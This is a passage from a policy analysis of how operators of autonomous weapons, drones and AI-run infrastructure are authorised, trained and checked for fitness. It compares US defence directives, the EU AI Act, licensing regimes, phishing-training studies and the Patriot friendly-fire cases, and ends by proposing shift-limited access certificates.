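The changes to the interface rules are more useful to operators, who can act on transparent feedback during the attack, whereas traceable feedback mainly helps an investigator afterwards. The 2023 text also calls for technology and data sources that the relevant staff can audit and explain. This standard is hard for a neural network to meet because operators often cannot see why it produced an output.

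The two versions are nearly identical on training. The services must certify that operators have learned a weapon's capabilities and the tactics for using it. They must also review the training periodically so that operators understand the limits of the weapon's autonomy under realistic conditions, including when an enemy is trying to mislead it. The directive sets no exam, minimum hours or expiry date, and has no rules on sleep, alcohol or stress, although a service could add all of these itself.

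For most autonomous weapons, senior officials must approve the project before formal development and again before fielding. The two reviews covered 11 points in 2012 and cover 14 in the 2023 version, including whether adequate training exists. Semi-autonomous weapons don't need these reviews, so if a drone attacks only targets that its operator selects, the main check on training is the service's own certificate. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the reviews for urgent military need.

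Whether a weapon counts as autonomous or semi-autonomous may depend on a setting. According to Just Security, some weapons can operate fully autonomously but count as semi-autonomous because doctrine and policy require an operator's approval. Anyone who switched off the approval step would turn such a weapon into one that normally needs a senior review. The directive bars commanders from allowing this change without the proper approval. A technical control could make the weapon accept the change only with the signatures of the officials entitled to approve it.

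Michael Horowitz, the official whose office handled the 2023 revision, called it "not a major policy change" when it came out (Breaking Defense, 2023). The training rules support his description.

### The update that NSPM-11 ordered

President Trump's June 2026 memorandum, NSPM-11, set a deadline of 3 September for a new version of the directive. Nearly three weeks after that date, *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) still based its argument about weapons reviews on the 2023 text. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a replacement by early December, but it may have issued one without announcing it, and the memorandum also ordered a classified annex. People outside the department therefore can't yet say what the update changes for operators.

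In the memorandum, the White House calls for weapons AI that respects "the chain of command and operational authorities", which is close to a demand that it obey only authorised people. It also orders agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable or degrade an AI system on which US forces depend, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

A supplier whose keys let it send an update or switch off a model remotely has authority over the weapon, even if no one calls the supplier an operator. This can easily happen, as with ArduPilot's secure boot, which includes the developers' own keys. A US military owner would presumably have to remove those keys. The government would then have to sign every urgent repair itself, which could delay fixing a dangerous fault.

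The memorandum also ordered a national security AI curriculum within 120 days, by 3 October, to teach staff how to use AI under the applicable rules and keep them up to date on what current systems can and can't do. This is general education, and the memorandum doesn't require anyone to pass it before commanding a weapon.

A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the Defense Secretary about the risks of a rapid update. He asked how the department would protect service members and allies if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment.

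There is pressure to move faster, though. Wood and Hamilton explain that testing a machine-learning system can take longer than its supplier takes to build the next version, and that small changes to the training data can alter the system's behaviour in ways that are hard to interpret. Operator training can also fall behind. If a supplier retrains a model every month and the service revises its course once a year, operators could be relying on lessons about a model eleven versions old.

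Wood and Hamilton propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defence companies, so that review runs alongside development. The advisers could also warn instructors about a change before it reached the field. But companies would decide whether to ask for their advice, and the advisers would have no power of oversight, so they would be of little use against a careless company.

### The Senate panel's draft

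Congress may put some of the directive's principles into law. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill with rules for autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). Senator Mark Kelly had pressed for a provision to keep lethal force under human authority (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, 2026).

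The directive's central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", has never had an agreed definition. Just Security cites a 2016 US statement that presented the vagueness as deliberate, because the right level of judgment depends on the situation. The Senate draft is more specific. Operators must be able to supervise the weapon and to intervene or end an attack, and a fail-safe must let them take manual control. The weapon must also record how it selected its targets and send operators enough data to monitor it.

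An investigator could use those records to learn why a model selected a vehicle as a target, but they would be less useful for establishing who approved the attack if ten consoles shared one key. The requirements, as the Arms Control Association summarises them, cover what an operator must be able to do but don't include a check of the operator's identity.

The draft would also write the existing senior review into law and create a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It would make the Pentagon's office for operational testing responsible for ensuring that weapons work against an adaptive enemy. The Pentagon's budget request that year cut the office's funding by two-thirds, and a legal duty to test thoroughly won't achieve much without people to do the testing.

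The draft is stricter on nuclear weapons. It prohibits using AI for any decision to launch or detonate one, though it doesn't ban using AI to help choose nuclear targets. The committee otherwise largely endorses autonomous weapons and urges the department to "maximize uses" of them. None of this is binding until both houses pass a final bill and the president signs it.

More specific rules for operators may come from the Pentagon's personnel system. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November 2026 sets a deadline of 4 December for directing the services on career fields and ratings (job specialities) in robotics. A career field usually has its own courses, qualifications and grounds for removal, so one in robotics could give drone operators across the services something closer to a licence. The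 memo leaves those standards to others. The new Autonomous Warfare Command is due to start operating by 1 October 2027.

### Allies with different standards

Operators in a coalition may have to work under more than one standard. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, Australia's partners word their requirements differently. The United States requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", the United Kingdom "appropriate human oversight", and NATO "appropriate levels of judgment and care" with clear human responsibility. Australia has not chosen among these standards in published doctrine.

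In the article's hypothetical scenario, an Australian commander has 90 seconds to authorise a strike. A partner's AI model has recommended the target, and intelligence staff the commander has never met built the case for it. The legal officer has 30 seconds to give advice. The commander doesn't know whether to apply the partner's standard or Australia's, because no procedure specifies which one applies.

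Every signature in this example could be valid. The commander is authorised, and may be rested and well trained, but the institution hasn't defined what a proper approval involves.

The Cove offers several draft procedures. In one, the operator reads out the recommendation, the model's confidence, the model's name and where its data came from, and the commander acknowledges each item before authorising the strike. In another, a second person must approve strikes above a set risk level. A script for the legal officer has five questions, which leaves six seconds for each if the officer has only 30 seconds. Units would need to answer some of the questions before the recommendation arrived, or allow more time for the decision.

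### Drafting international rules in Geneva

International law requires commanders to distinguish fighters from civilians and to avoid excessive civilian harm, but no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed one in Geneva for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as blinding lasers. Their expert group was instructed to agree by consensus on elements of an "instrument", without deciding in advance what kind, according to UNODA (2025), the UN's disarmament office.

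According to a United Nations transcript, the group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* reports that 128 countries backed the agreement. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) describes the report as significantly watered down but says a record number of states now support negotiating binding rules.

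In August, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate from the group's text, 66 of them parties to the convention. That is just over half of the parties, if the convention has 128. Half is far from enough because the forum works by consensus, so a single government can block agreement by objecting.

The main objections came from the United States and Russia, which argue that existing law is sufficient. Supporters of new rules reply that existing law places duties on states and people, and that it may be unclear who is accountable when a machine selects the target. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported that diplomats doubted in September whether the talks would succeed.

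The expert group's mandate was due to end in 2026, so further work on its text needed a new decision from governments. The convention's review conference was scheduled for 16 to 20 November, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Seventh CCW Review Conference*. Stop Killer Robots called it a turning point for moving from shared understandings to action, since states now had a text to start negotiating from.

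The expert group's drafts called for "context appropriate human judgment and control". Such a rule would help only if the person exercising control were authorised to do so. A state could require a human to approve every attack and still field drones that accept the approval from any console with the fleet's shared key. Negotiators could close this gap without naming a technology, by adding one sentence that requires weapons to verify that an approval comes from an authorised person.

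### What the EU AI Act asks of plant owners

The EU AI Act of 2024 is the broadest AI law covering infrastructure. It doesn't apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption depends on how a system is used, so a company that sells the same system to an army and a waterworks must comply with the Act for the waterworks.

The Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A model that monitors water pressure at the pumping station to prevent burst pipes would probably qualify, but one that only schedules fence painting would not. Civil drones fall mostly under aviation law, even when AI is part of their safety equipment.

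The Act calls an organisation that uses an AI system its "deployer". At a plant, this is usually the owner. Article 26 requires the deployer of a high-risk system to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. A night-shift technician who understands the system perfectly still lacks the authority to oversee it if company policy forbids her to switch it off without calling a manager.

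Owners must also follow the supplier's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. That would have been long enough to investigate the attacks on Polish heat plants, if the logs were stored outside the controllers that staff reset.

The supplier has other duties. Article 14 requires it to design the system so that overseers can understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it safely. Article 15 requires the system to resist unauthorised people who try to alter its use, output or performance, and specifically mentions corrupted training data and inputs designed to mislead a model. Under these two articles, a supplier should consider outsiders who send false commands as well as those who try to mislead the system, for example by putting up a misleading sign.

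The Act doesn't require overseers to pass an exam, complete a minimum number of training hours or be tested for fitness for duty. It does require two people to confirm a match from certain remote identification systems, such as facial recognition, before anyone acts on it. It has no similar requirement for opening a dam's gates on an AI system's recommendation. A separate EU law, the NIS2 Directive, fills part of the gap by requiring important infrastructure companies to control access and use multi-factor authentication where appropriate.

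A general duty to ensure that staff know enough about AI took effect on 2 February 2025. The high-risk rules for infrastructure were originally due to take effect on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for infrastructure and other listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery. The later dates apply only if the amending law has taken effect, which an owner can confirm in the current official text.

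If a private company's AI system is already in use when the high-risk rules start to apply, the rules will cover it only after a significant change to its design. Plants keep equipment for decades, so an owner who installs a system shortly before that date could run it for years with no legal duty to appoint a trained overseer. Systems meant for public authorities must instead comply by a final deadline, which the Act originally set at August 2030.

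### Licences for reactors, grids and drones

Licensing is a stricter way to regulate people, because someone who fails the test can't do the job. The table compares three kinds of licence. In 2025, the US president ordered the country's nuclear and aviation regulators to rewrite parts of their rules, with deadlines in 2026, so some US details may have changed.

| | US reactor operator | North American grid operator | US drone pilot (Part 107) | EU drone pilot |
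|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry test | Written exam and a practical operating test | Written exam | 60-question exam, no flight test | Online exam; further exams or practical assessment for riskier flights |
| Required hours | At least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every three months | 140 to 200 hours of further training every three years, depending on the job | None | No general minimum |
| Renewal | Every six years, with continuous retraining | Every three years | Online course every two years | Usually every five years |
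| Removal | Regulator can suspend or revoke the licence | Suspension, then loss, if training hours are missing | Regulator can suspend or revoke the certificate | National authority can limit, suspend or revoke the certificate |

A US reactor licence covers a particular plant, so a qualified operator can't simply move to another control room. Before taking the licensing test, applicants normally must make at least five significant changes to the reactor's power or reactivity, at the plant or on an approved simulator. Because licensed operators can get out of practice, those who don't work enough shifts must spend 40 hours under supervision before returning to full duty.

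The reactor regime also has the most thorough checks on fitness. Operators must have a medical examination every two years and take random drug and alcohol tests. Each year, the number of random tests must be at least half the number of workers in the programme. The rules limit work to 16 hours in any 24, 26 in any 48, and 72 in any seven days. Nuclear weapons duty involves similar screening, but the reactor rules apply to a civilian workforce.

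Grid operators who direct the high-voltage network in real time need a certificate from NERC. NERC's standards also require training in the tasks each job involves, some of it on simulators. Anyone with access to the more important control systems must pass an identity and background check, which the company repeats at least every seven years. But the certificate requires no medical examination, and the standards don't require drug tests or limit working hours. A company may set its own limits, but if it doesn't, an exhausted dispatcher can keep working with a valid certificate.

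The American drone certificate requires much less. Under Part 107 of the federal aviation rules, a 16-year-old can qualify for commercial flights by scoring 70% on an exam and passing a security check, with no flight test. Pilots need a waiver to fly several drones at once, even though the main attraction of AI control is that one person can direct many machines.

Flights beyond the pilot's sight also need a waiver under Part 107. In August 2025, the Federal Aviation Administration proposed a new Part 108 that would make such flights routine and move most responsibility from the pilot to the company. The company would need a permit or certificate, and would appoint a supervisor and train the staff who oversee flights. Those staff would go through security vetting but wouldn't need a pilot's certificate. The company would also have to protect its systems against unauthorised access.

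This approach makes sense when software does most of the flying, because joystick skill matters less. But it also removes an outside exam just as each person's decisions begin to affect more aircraft. If an inspector visits a company once a year, the company's own managers decide who is competent between visits.

The EU sorts drone flights by risk. Pilots must pass an online exam for low-risk flights within their sight, and a second exam to fly heavier drones near people. Flights beyond the pilot's sight normally need an authorisation based on a risk assessment. A standard scenario lets companies skip that authorisation for some flights over sparsely populated areas, up to 1 kilometre from the pilot, or 2 kilometres with observers. Pilots of these flights must pass a theory exam and a practical assessment.

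EU drone law also has an explicit rule about the command link, which is rare. Class C2 covers drones weighing less than 4 kilograms, including camera drones, that may fly fairly close to people. These drones need a data link "protected against unauthorised access to the command and control functions". Directive 3000.09 has no such requirement.

### Comparing the demands

The next table shows what each regime requires of the person in charge. "Identity" means establishing who that person is, and "fitness" means being in a condition to work that day.

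| Regime | Identity | Access | Training | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | None | Protection against interference, in proportion to the harm | Certified by the service; no set hours | None |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | None | Overseers need authority; systems must resist unauthorised changes | Necessary competence and training; no set hours | None |
| US reactor operators | Identity and background check | Only licensed operators may work the controls, apart from supervised trainees | Exams, practice and retraining | Medical checks, random tests and limits on hours |
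| Grid operators under NERC | Identity and background check for important systems | According to need; fast removal after dismissal | Exam and further training | None |
| US drone pilots (Part 107) | Identity and security check | Certified pilot, or someone under that pilot's direct supervision | Exam and online refresher | Pilots judge their own condition; alcohol limits |
| EU drone pilots | Named certificate; drone owners register | Protected command link for class C2 | Exam, with practical training for some flights | Pilots must not fly when unfit, including from fatigue |

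Five cells contain no specific requirement. Four of them are the identity and fitness cells for the two regimes written with autonomy or AI in mind. Where a cell is empty, an organisation can satisfy that regime without checking that item, although general rules on cybersecurity, employment and military discipline cover some of these gaps.

Training is the only column in which every regime requires something of the person, and it is the easiest requirement to document. A company can keep a certificate for each employee and show the certificates to an inspector. Showing that those employees were alert at four in the morning requires records of shifts and rest, and someone willing to send a tired person home when the station is short of staff.

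The port's night guard was eighteen hours into her shift when she sent the drone low over the quay. At a US reactor, she would normally have been limited to sixteen. EU drone law forbids a pilot to fly when fatigue makes her unfit, and US drone rules forbid it if she has reason to know that her condition would interfere with safe flying. Both leave the first judgment of her fitness to the guard, though fatigue impairs that judgment. None of the six regimes requires the drone or its console to check how long she has been on duty before accepting her order.

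## How much can operator training contribute?

All six regimes require some training, but training can have three aims: keeping attackers from using an operator's access, judging whether an AI system's output is right, and taking over when the system fails. These aims require different skills, so a guard who never clicks on a suspicious link may still trust a drone's output when it wrongly labels a dock worker as an intruder.

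### Phishing tests at a hospital

An attacker doesn't need to forge a signature if someone gives them a working password. Phishing emails try to trick people into doing this or into clicking a link that installs malicious software. Phishing training is easier to study than training in most other security habits, because an employer can send harmless imitations and count how many people click.

Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed an unusually large experiment of this kind in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*. In 2023 UC San Diego Health, a Californian hospital group, sent 19,789 employees one imitation phishing email a month for eight months, after randomly assigning each to one of five groups. In four groups, anyone who clicked immediately saw a training page. The pages were either plain text or a set of questions, and covered either phishing in general or the email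 the person had just fallen for. In the fifth group, anyone who clicked saw only an ordinary error message.

The trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often on average. The choice of email mattered far more. Under 2% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, while 31% clicked on one about the vacation policy. Over the eight months, 56% of the staff clicked at least once.

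An attacker often needs only one click. Suppose a waterworks has 20 staff, and each has a 10% chance of clicking on a given phishing email. The chance that at least one of them clicks is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. If training lowers each person's chance to 8.3%, that figure falls only to 82%.

The effect was small partly because the training reached few people. In a typical month about 10% of the staff clicked, and people completed only 24% of the training sessions, so roughly 2.4% of a trained group finished a session each month. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds. People who had completed a question-and-answer session had 19% lower odds of clicking later. They may have been more careful to begin with, but Ho and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole difference, because people who completed the text version showed no such improvement.

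The hospital's staff also had to take an online security course every year. The researchers found no link between how recently people had taken it and how often they clicked. Those who were overdue did about as well as those who had finished within the past month. The course dates weren't assigned at random, but they depended largely on when each person had joined the hospital, so it's hard to see what could have hidden a large benefit from the training.

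Other studies have found larger effects, especially in laboratories, where volunteers in one study trained for 15 minutes. A few results from real workplaces are also encouraging. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) describes a 2017 field experiment by Jensen and colleagues with 355 students, faculty and staff at a university. Some learned additional rules for spotting phishing, while others learned mindfulness techniques, such as pausing to think about what they are being asked to do. When an imitation phishing email arrived ten days later, the mindfulness group did better than both the rules group and people with no training.

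Ten days is a short time, however. Ho and colleagues cite studies in which security quiz scores fell back to their old level after four or five months, or after only one. They also cite a 15-month experiment with 14,000 corporate employees in which the trained group clicked on phishing links more often than the untrained group.

Longer tests need an untrained group too. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) describes a year of monthly phishing simulations, the first in January before any compulsory training. Nobody received the same email twice, so simply comparing January with December would mix any effect of the training with differences between the emails.

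Keeping the operator's private key on a card can do more than training to protect against stolen passwords, because she can't type the key into a false website, however convincing the email. Training still has to cover what the card can't prevent, such as lending it to a colleague or leaving a console unlocked. It may also encourage people to report mistakes quickly, which would let the owner cancel a key before anyone misused it. The hospital experiment counted clicks but not reports, so it may have missed this benefit.

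### What the Patriot crews saw

The US Army's Patriot system fires missiles at aircraft and incoming missiles. An operator must authorise each shot in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait at night. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), as the Tornado began its descent, the Patriot crew's radar screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight towards them. Patriot's computer had compared the aircraft's flight path with criteria broad enough to cover such missiles from all over the world.

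The battery also checked whether the object was friendly. Military aircraft carry an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) device that automatically answers a coded radio query. The Tornado sent no answer, most likely because of a power failure that the cockpit instruments didn't show. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery hadn't loaded that code.

The crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react fast and trust the system. It had focused on generic threats and covered little about Iraq's actual weapons or how to recognise false alarms. They fired, and both airmen died. If they had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. US investigators concluded that the crew had acted in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived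 Self-Defense'* (2004).

Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of air defence systems, describes the second case in *Patriot Wars*. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders left Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby so that someone could check again before firing. Radar interference then produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only for crews to prepare. Because the system was in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile to hit, and the interceptor homed in on a US Navy F-18 instead.

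This order was genuine and came from an officer entitled to give it, so a signature on it would have changed nothing. He either didn't know or had forgotten what the order would do in that mode. A console that displayed "this will fire" might have changed the outcome.

### Who was at fault?

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, found three shortfalls. Encrypted IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Air defence systems shared too little information, which could leave a battery "very much alone". Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for this war. The board recommended more operator control, with changes to software and displays as well as training.

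Trusting the system was dangerous partly because enemy missiles were so rare compared with friendly aircraft. Over 30 days, Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. The board estimated that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If there were five million observations and the system mistook an aircraft for a missile once in every million, it would have produced five false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so over a third of its alarms would have been false. A crew told only how accurate the system was would not expect so many false alarms.

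Major General Michael Vane, then head of air defence artillery, was worried about the crews' "lack of vigilance" and "unwarranted trust in automation", according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone*. Hawley agrees that the crews trusted the system too much but mostly blames the Army, which used less experienced crews and shortened their training after the 1991 Gulf War. The Army's own board of inquiry criticised the training for relying on "rote drills" instead of critical thinking. In Hawley's view, a poorly trained crew makes an automated system fully automatic in practice, even if the rules require human control.

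He had warned about these dangers in a working paper in 1992, which makes his explanation more convincing than one written after the event, though it also gives him a reason to favour it. He is also pessimistic about training. He no longer knows what "adequately trained" would mean for people who supervise a nearly autonomous weapon, because staying alert for hours while nothing happens may be more than anyone can do.

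The Army changed its courses after 2003. Trainees now practise cases like these and learn to question how the system has classified an object. But Hawley reported that, as of 2017, the courses were not much longer, crews still moved to other jobs before they became really proficient, and similar errors still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script.

### Do people trust AI too much?

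Later experiments have had mixed results. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries seven or ten seconds to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. (Horowitz is the official whose office handled the 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09.) Participants then usually received advice from what was described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

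Among people who received the AI's advice, the chance of changing their answer was 19% for those least familiar with AI, 29% for those with moderate familiarity, and 22% for those most familiar. A short introduction to AI might therefore make operators more inclined to defer to it than no introduction. The evidence for this is only suggestive, because the experiment compared different people and didn't follow anyone through a course. The figures also include people who changed a wrong answer to a right one.

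In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier experiment.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in the practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice, as a share of the easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
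| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong, after adjustments | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The adjustments cover practice scores, knowledge of and attitudes to AI, age and sex, so the cadets' advantage doesn't come only from being better at recognising aircraft. Kahn and colleagues suspect that military training helps but acknowledge that they can't prove it, because West Point selects its students and three years of news about AI separated the two surveys. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested as when told that it was still being tested, while this made little difference to the public. An instructor could build on this by telling operators how well a model performed in tests, and in what conditions.

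Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds. This figure probably overstates their distrust, because the analysis seems to include people who had already given the right answer and kept it. The analysis covers 516 cadet rounds, almost as many as the total expected from all the easier rounds with AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9, or about 524).

Serving military personnel can also be too wary of AI. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) used a realistic copy of an AI system that recommends targets. Its two experiments involved 2,015 Israeli military personnel (abstract reproduced in Schneier, 2026, *AI for Military Support*). Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers rather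 than the AI. The gap was widest when many civilians might die, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study. A difference in approval rates shows which source people prefer, but not how often they would approve a wrong target. Circumstances may also explain why these participants were warier than the Patriot crew, who believed a missile was about to hit them.

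Automation can also affect how a crew works together. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* describes an experiment in which some flight crews received incorrect automated prompts. These crews made the mistake the prompts suggested more often than crews with only a paper checklist did, and they talked less before acting. Training each person separately would not address this. The procedure drafted for Australian commanders at least requires people to talk, because one person reads the AI's recommendation aloud and another acknowledges each part.

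### Taking over when the AI fails

People who mostly watch a machine get little practice at running it. Hawley writes that they are slower to notice a problem and to act on it, and that over the years they can lose basic skills. Airline pilots who rely heavily on automatic flight controls already have this difficulty.

Simulators can provide some of the missing practice. Suppose 12 operators take turns running the pumping station alone, and its AI fails four times a year. Each operator would face a real failure about once every three years. With one simulator session a month, she would practise about 36 times between real failures.

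A simulator contains only the failures that somebody thought to put in it. Hawley considers extreme situations the hardest to train for, and those are when a person most needs to step in. He recommends giving trainees difficult cases that test how well they understand the system. For example, an instructor could have the model report a normal water level while the simulated tank overflows without an alarm. Staff could also run the station by hand for one shift a month. This would give them practice and exercise the real valves, but it would require extra people and a day without storms.

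Dakota Digital Academy's opinion piece *Limits to Automated & AI-Controlled Military Systems* goes further, calling for slower deployment of AI that displaces human skills and for restoring some training in the skills already lost. This would let operators return to manual control, but it also means paying for both an automated and a manual way of doing the same job.

CISA and its eight partner agencies advise plant operators to check an AI system's output against other instruments. If the model classifies a pump as working because its motor is running, the operator can check the flow meter to see whether water is moving. But she has to know which instruments are independent of the model. If the flow figure on her screen is itself the model's estimate, the comparison is worthless, so training has to cover how the plant's sensors connect to the AI.

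The check also takes time, which a plant operator often has and a drone operator may not. If the port's supervisor watches five drones and needs 20 seconds to work out why one is behaving abnormally, that drone will have travelled 300 metres by then if it is flying at 15 metres per second. Training could not make her react fast enough to prevent this, but the drone could be built to hover as soon as it detects a fault, which would give her the 20 seconds.

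Military drone courses vary greatly in length. The US Air Force takes about a year to train a new pilot for the Reaper, a large armed drone. In August 2025 the US Army began the Unmanned Advanced Lethality Course, a three-week course at Fort Rucker, Alabama. Soldiers learn to fly, repair and fight with small drones, and practise on simulators before live flights. At 40 hours a week, the course takes 120 hours, less than the further training a North American grid operator needs every three years to stay certified.

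Three weeks may be enough to learn to fly a simple drone, but it leaves little time to learn how a targeting model fails or to practise taking over from one. As the Pentagon starts preparing troops to command swarms by voice, flying skill will matter less, and a short course could use some of its flying hours to teach operators to judge the AI's reports. Instructors will have less evidence on how to teach this than on how to teach flying.

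### Does training excuse bad design?

A training course is usually quicker and cheaper than a redesign, so organisations have a reason to prescribe one whatever the problem. The Tornado inquiry supports this objection. It found eight contributory factors, and only one involved training, along with the doctrine on when to fire. The others included the computer's broad criteria, the missing codes, the fault in the aircraft's IFF, and flight routes that took no account of where the Patriot batteries were. The remedies included a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure.

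Relying on training also makes it easy to blame the operator afterwards. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer in the F-18 case for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted and reflected hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

The reply is that some failures have no technical remedy. Narrower criteria might have saved the Tornado, but they could also miss a real missile that flew in an unusual way, and better software can't remove that conflict. Operators can also be wrong to overrule the machine. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. Its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this. Training the crew to distrust the system would have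 made things worse.

Both arguments seem right about different parts of the problem. Training helps when an operator has time to think, information that doesn't come from the AI, and a useful action to take. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide, and holding fire would probably have prevented it. But the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so even a crew trained to doubt the symbol on their screen would have had no wider picture of the air traffic to check it against.

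Limiting authority is another option. After the F-18 was lost, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. No Patriot fired again during the campaign, so the rule prevented further mistakes. No more ballistic missiles arrived, but if they had, the rule might have prevented a successful defence, because there is often too little time to ask permission before a missile lands.

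### Access that lapses with training

An organisation could make access depend directly on training and fitness. At the start of a shift, the operator puts her card into the console. A server checks her training and medical records and, if they are in order, signs a certificate that names her, lists the commands she may give and expires when the shift is due to end. The drone or controller checks only the signature, the permissions and the time, so it never receives the records.

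| Condition | Who confirms it | How long it lasts | What happens when it lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current job | Personnel office | One shift | No access |
| Takeover drill in a simulator | Instructor | 90 days | No supervision of the AI; manual control only |
| Fit to work today | Supervisor | One shift | No new certificate |
| Hours on duty | Shift system | 12 hours | Only commands that make things safer, such as hover or land |

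Certificates that expire after 12 hours would have stopped the port's night guard from flying the drone low over the quay. She was 18 hours into a double shift, so her certificate would have expired six hours earlier. The technician who left the pumping station in the spring would also have lost access within 12 hours of his last certificate being issued, even if nobody remembered to change a password. The station would first have to replace its shared account with individual cards.

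A takeover drill is a better condition for access than an annual security course because it tests something the operator may have to do that night. At UC San Diego Health, an average of 83.7% of employees were up to date with their annual course, so about one in six were overdue. Suppose the pumping station had the same rate and two operators on each night shift. If access depended on the course, and lapses were independent, both operators would be locked out on about ten nights a year (0.163² × 365). Managers would learn to watch the dates, but the course made no measurable difference to who clicked on phishing links. There is no good evidence yet that 90 days is the right interval between drills.

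Fitness is harder to confirm because a supervisor who is short of staff has a reason to approve everyone, and an operator who loses pay when she reports sleeping badly will stop reporting it. The nuclear weapons programme's rule that removal from duty is not a punishment would also help here.

Locking out an exhausted operator would do the most harm in an emergency. A flood might keep the relief crew at home, leaving one operator at the pumping station in her twelfth hour as the water rises. If the chance of disaster were 1 in 50 with a rested operator, 1 in 10 with an exhausted one, and 1 in 2 with nobody in the control room, locking her out would make a disaster five times as likely.

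The system therefore needs a way to extend her access. A second person, possibly at another site, might approve two more hours after speaking to her. If the telephone lines were down, she could break the seal on an emergency card that works without the server and raises an alarm when used. The alarm is necessary because a crew that gets locked out ten nights a year will soon use the card routinely.

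An attacker could also target the server. If it stopped working, everybody would lose access at the next shift change. The owner could issue week-long certificates, but a dismissed employee might then keep access for a week. An army would need long-lasting certificates for units that expect to lose contact. It also can't rest every exhausted pilot during battle, so it might apply the limit on hours only to a few decisions, such as enlarging the area where a drone may strike, and require a rested second officer for those.

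Several fields already use parts of this design. US reactor operators who work too few shifts can't do full duty until they have had supervised practice, though this rule is enforced by managers rather than by the reactor's controls. NERC requires people to be trained before a company gives them access to the more important grid systems, and again at least every 15 months, with an exception for emergencies. The US military has commonly suspended the network accounts of people who missed their annual security course. The hospital's results give the least reason to use this kind of condition.

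Checks by the machine itself are rarer. Some convicted drunk drivers must have an alcohol interlock, which keeps the car from starting until the driver passes a breath test. Most long-distance trucks in the United States carry an electronic log of the driver's hours, but it doesn't stop the truck when the driver goes over the limit. No publicly documented weapon or plant controller seems to lock out operators based on their training or hours.
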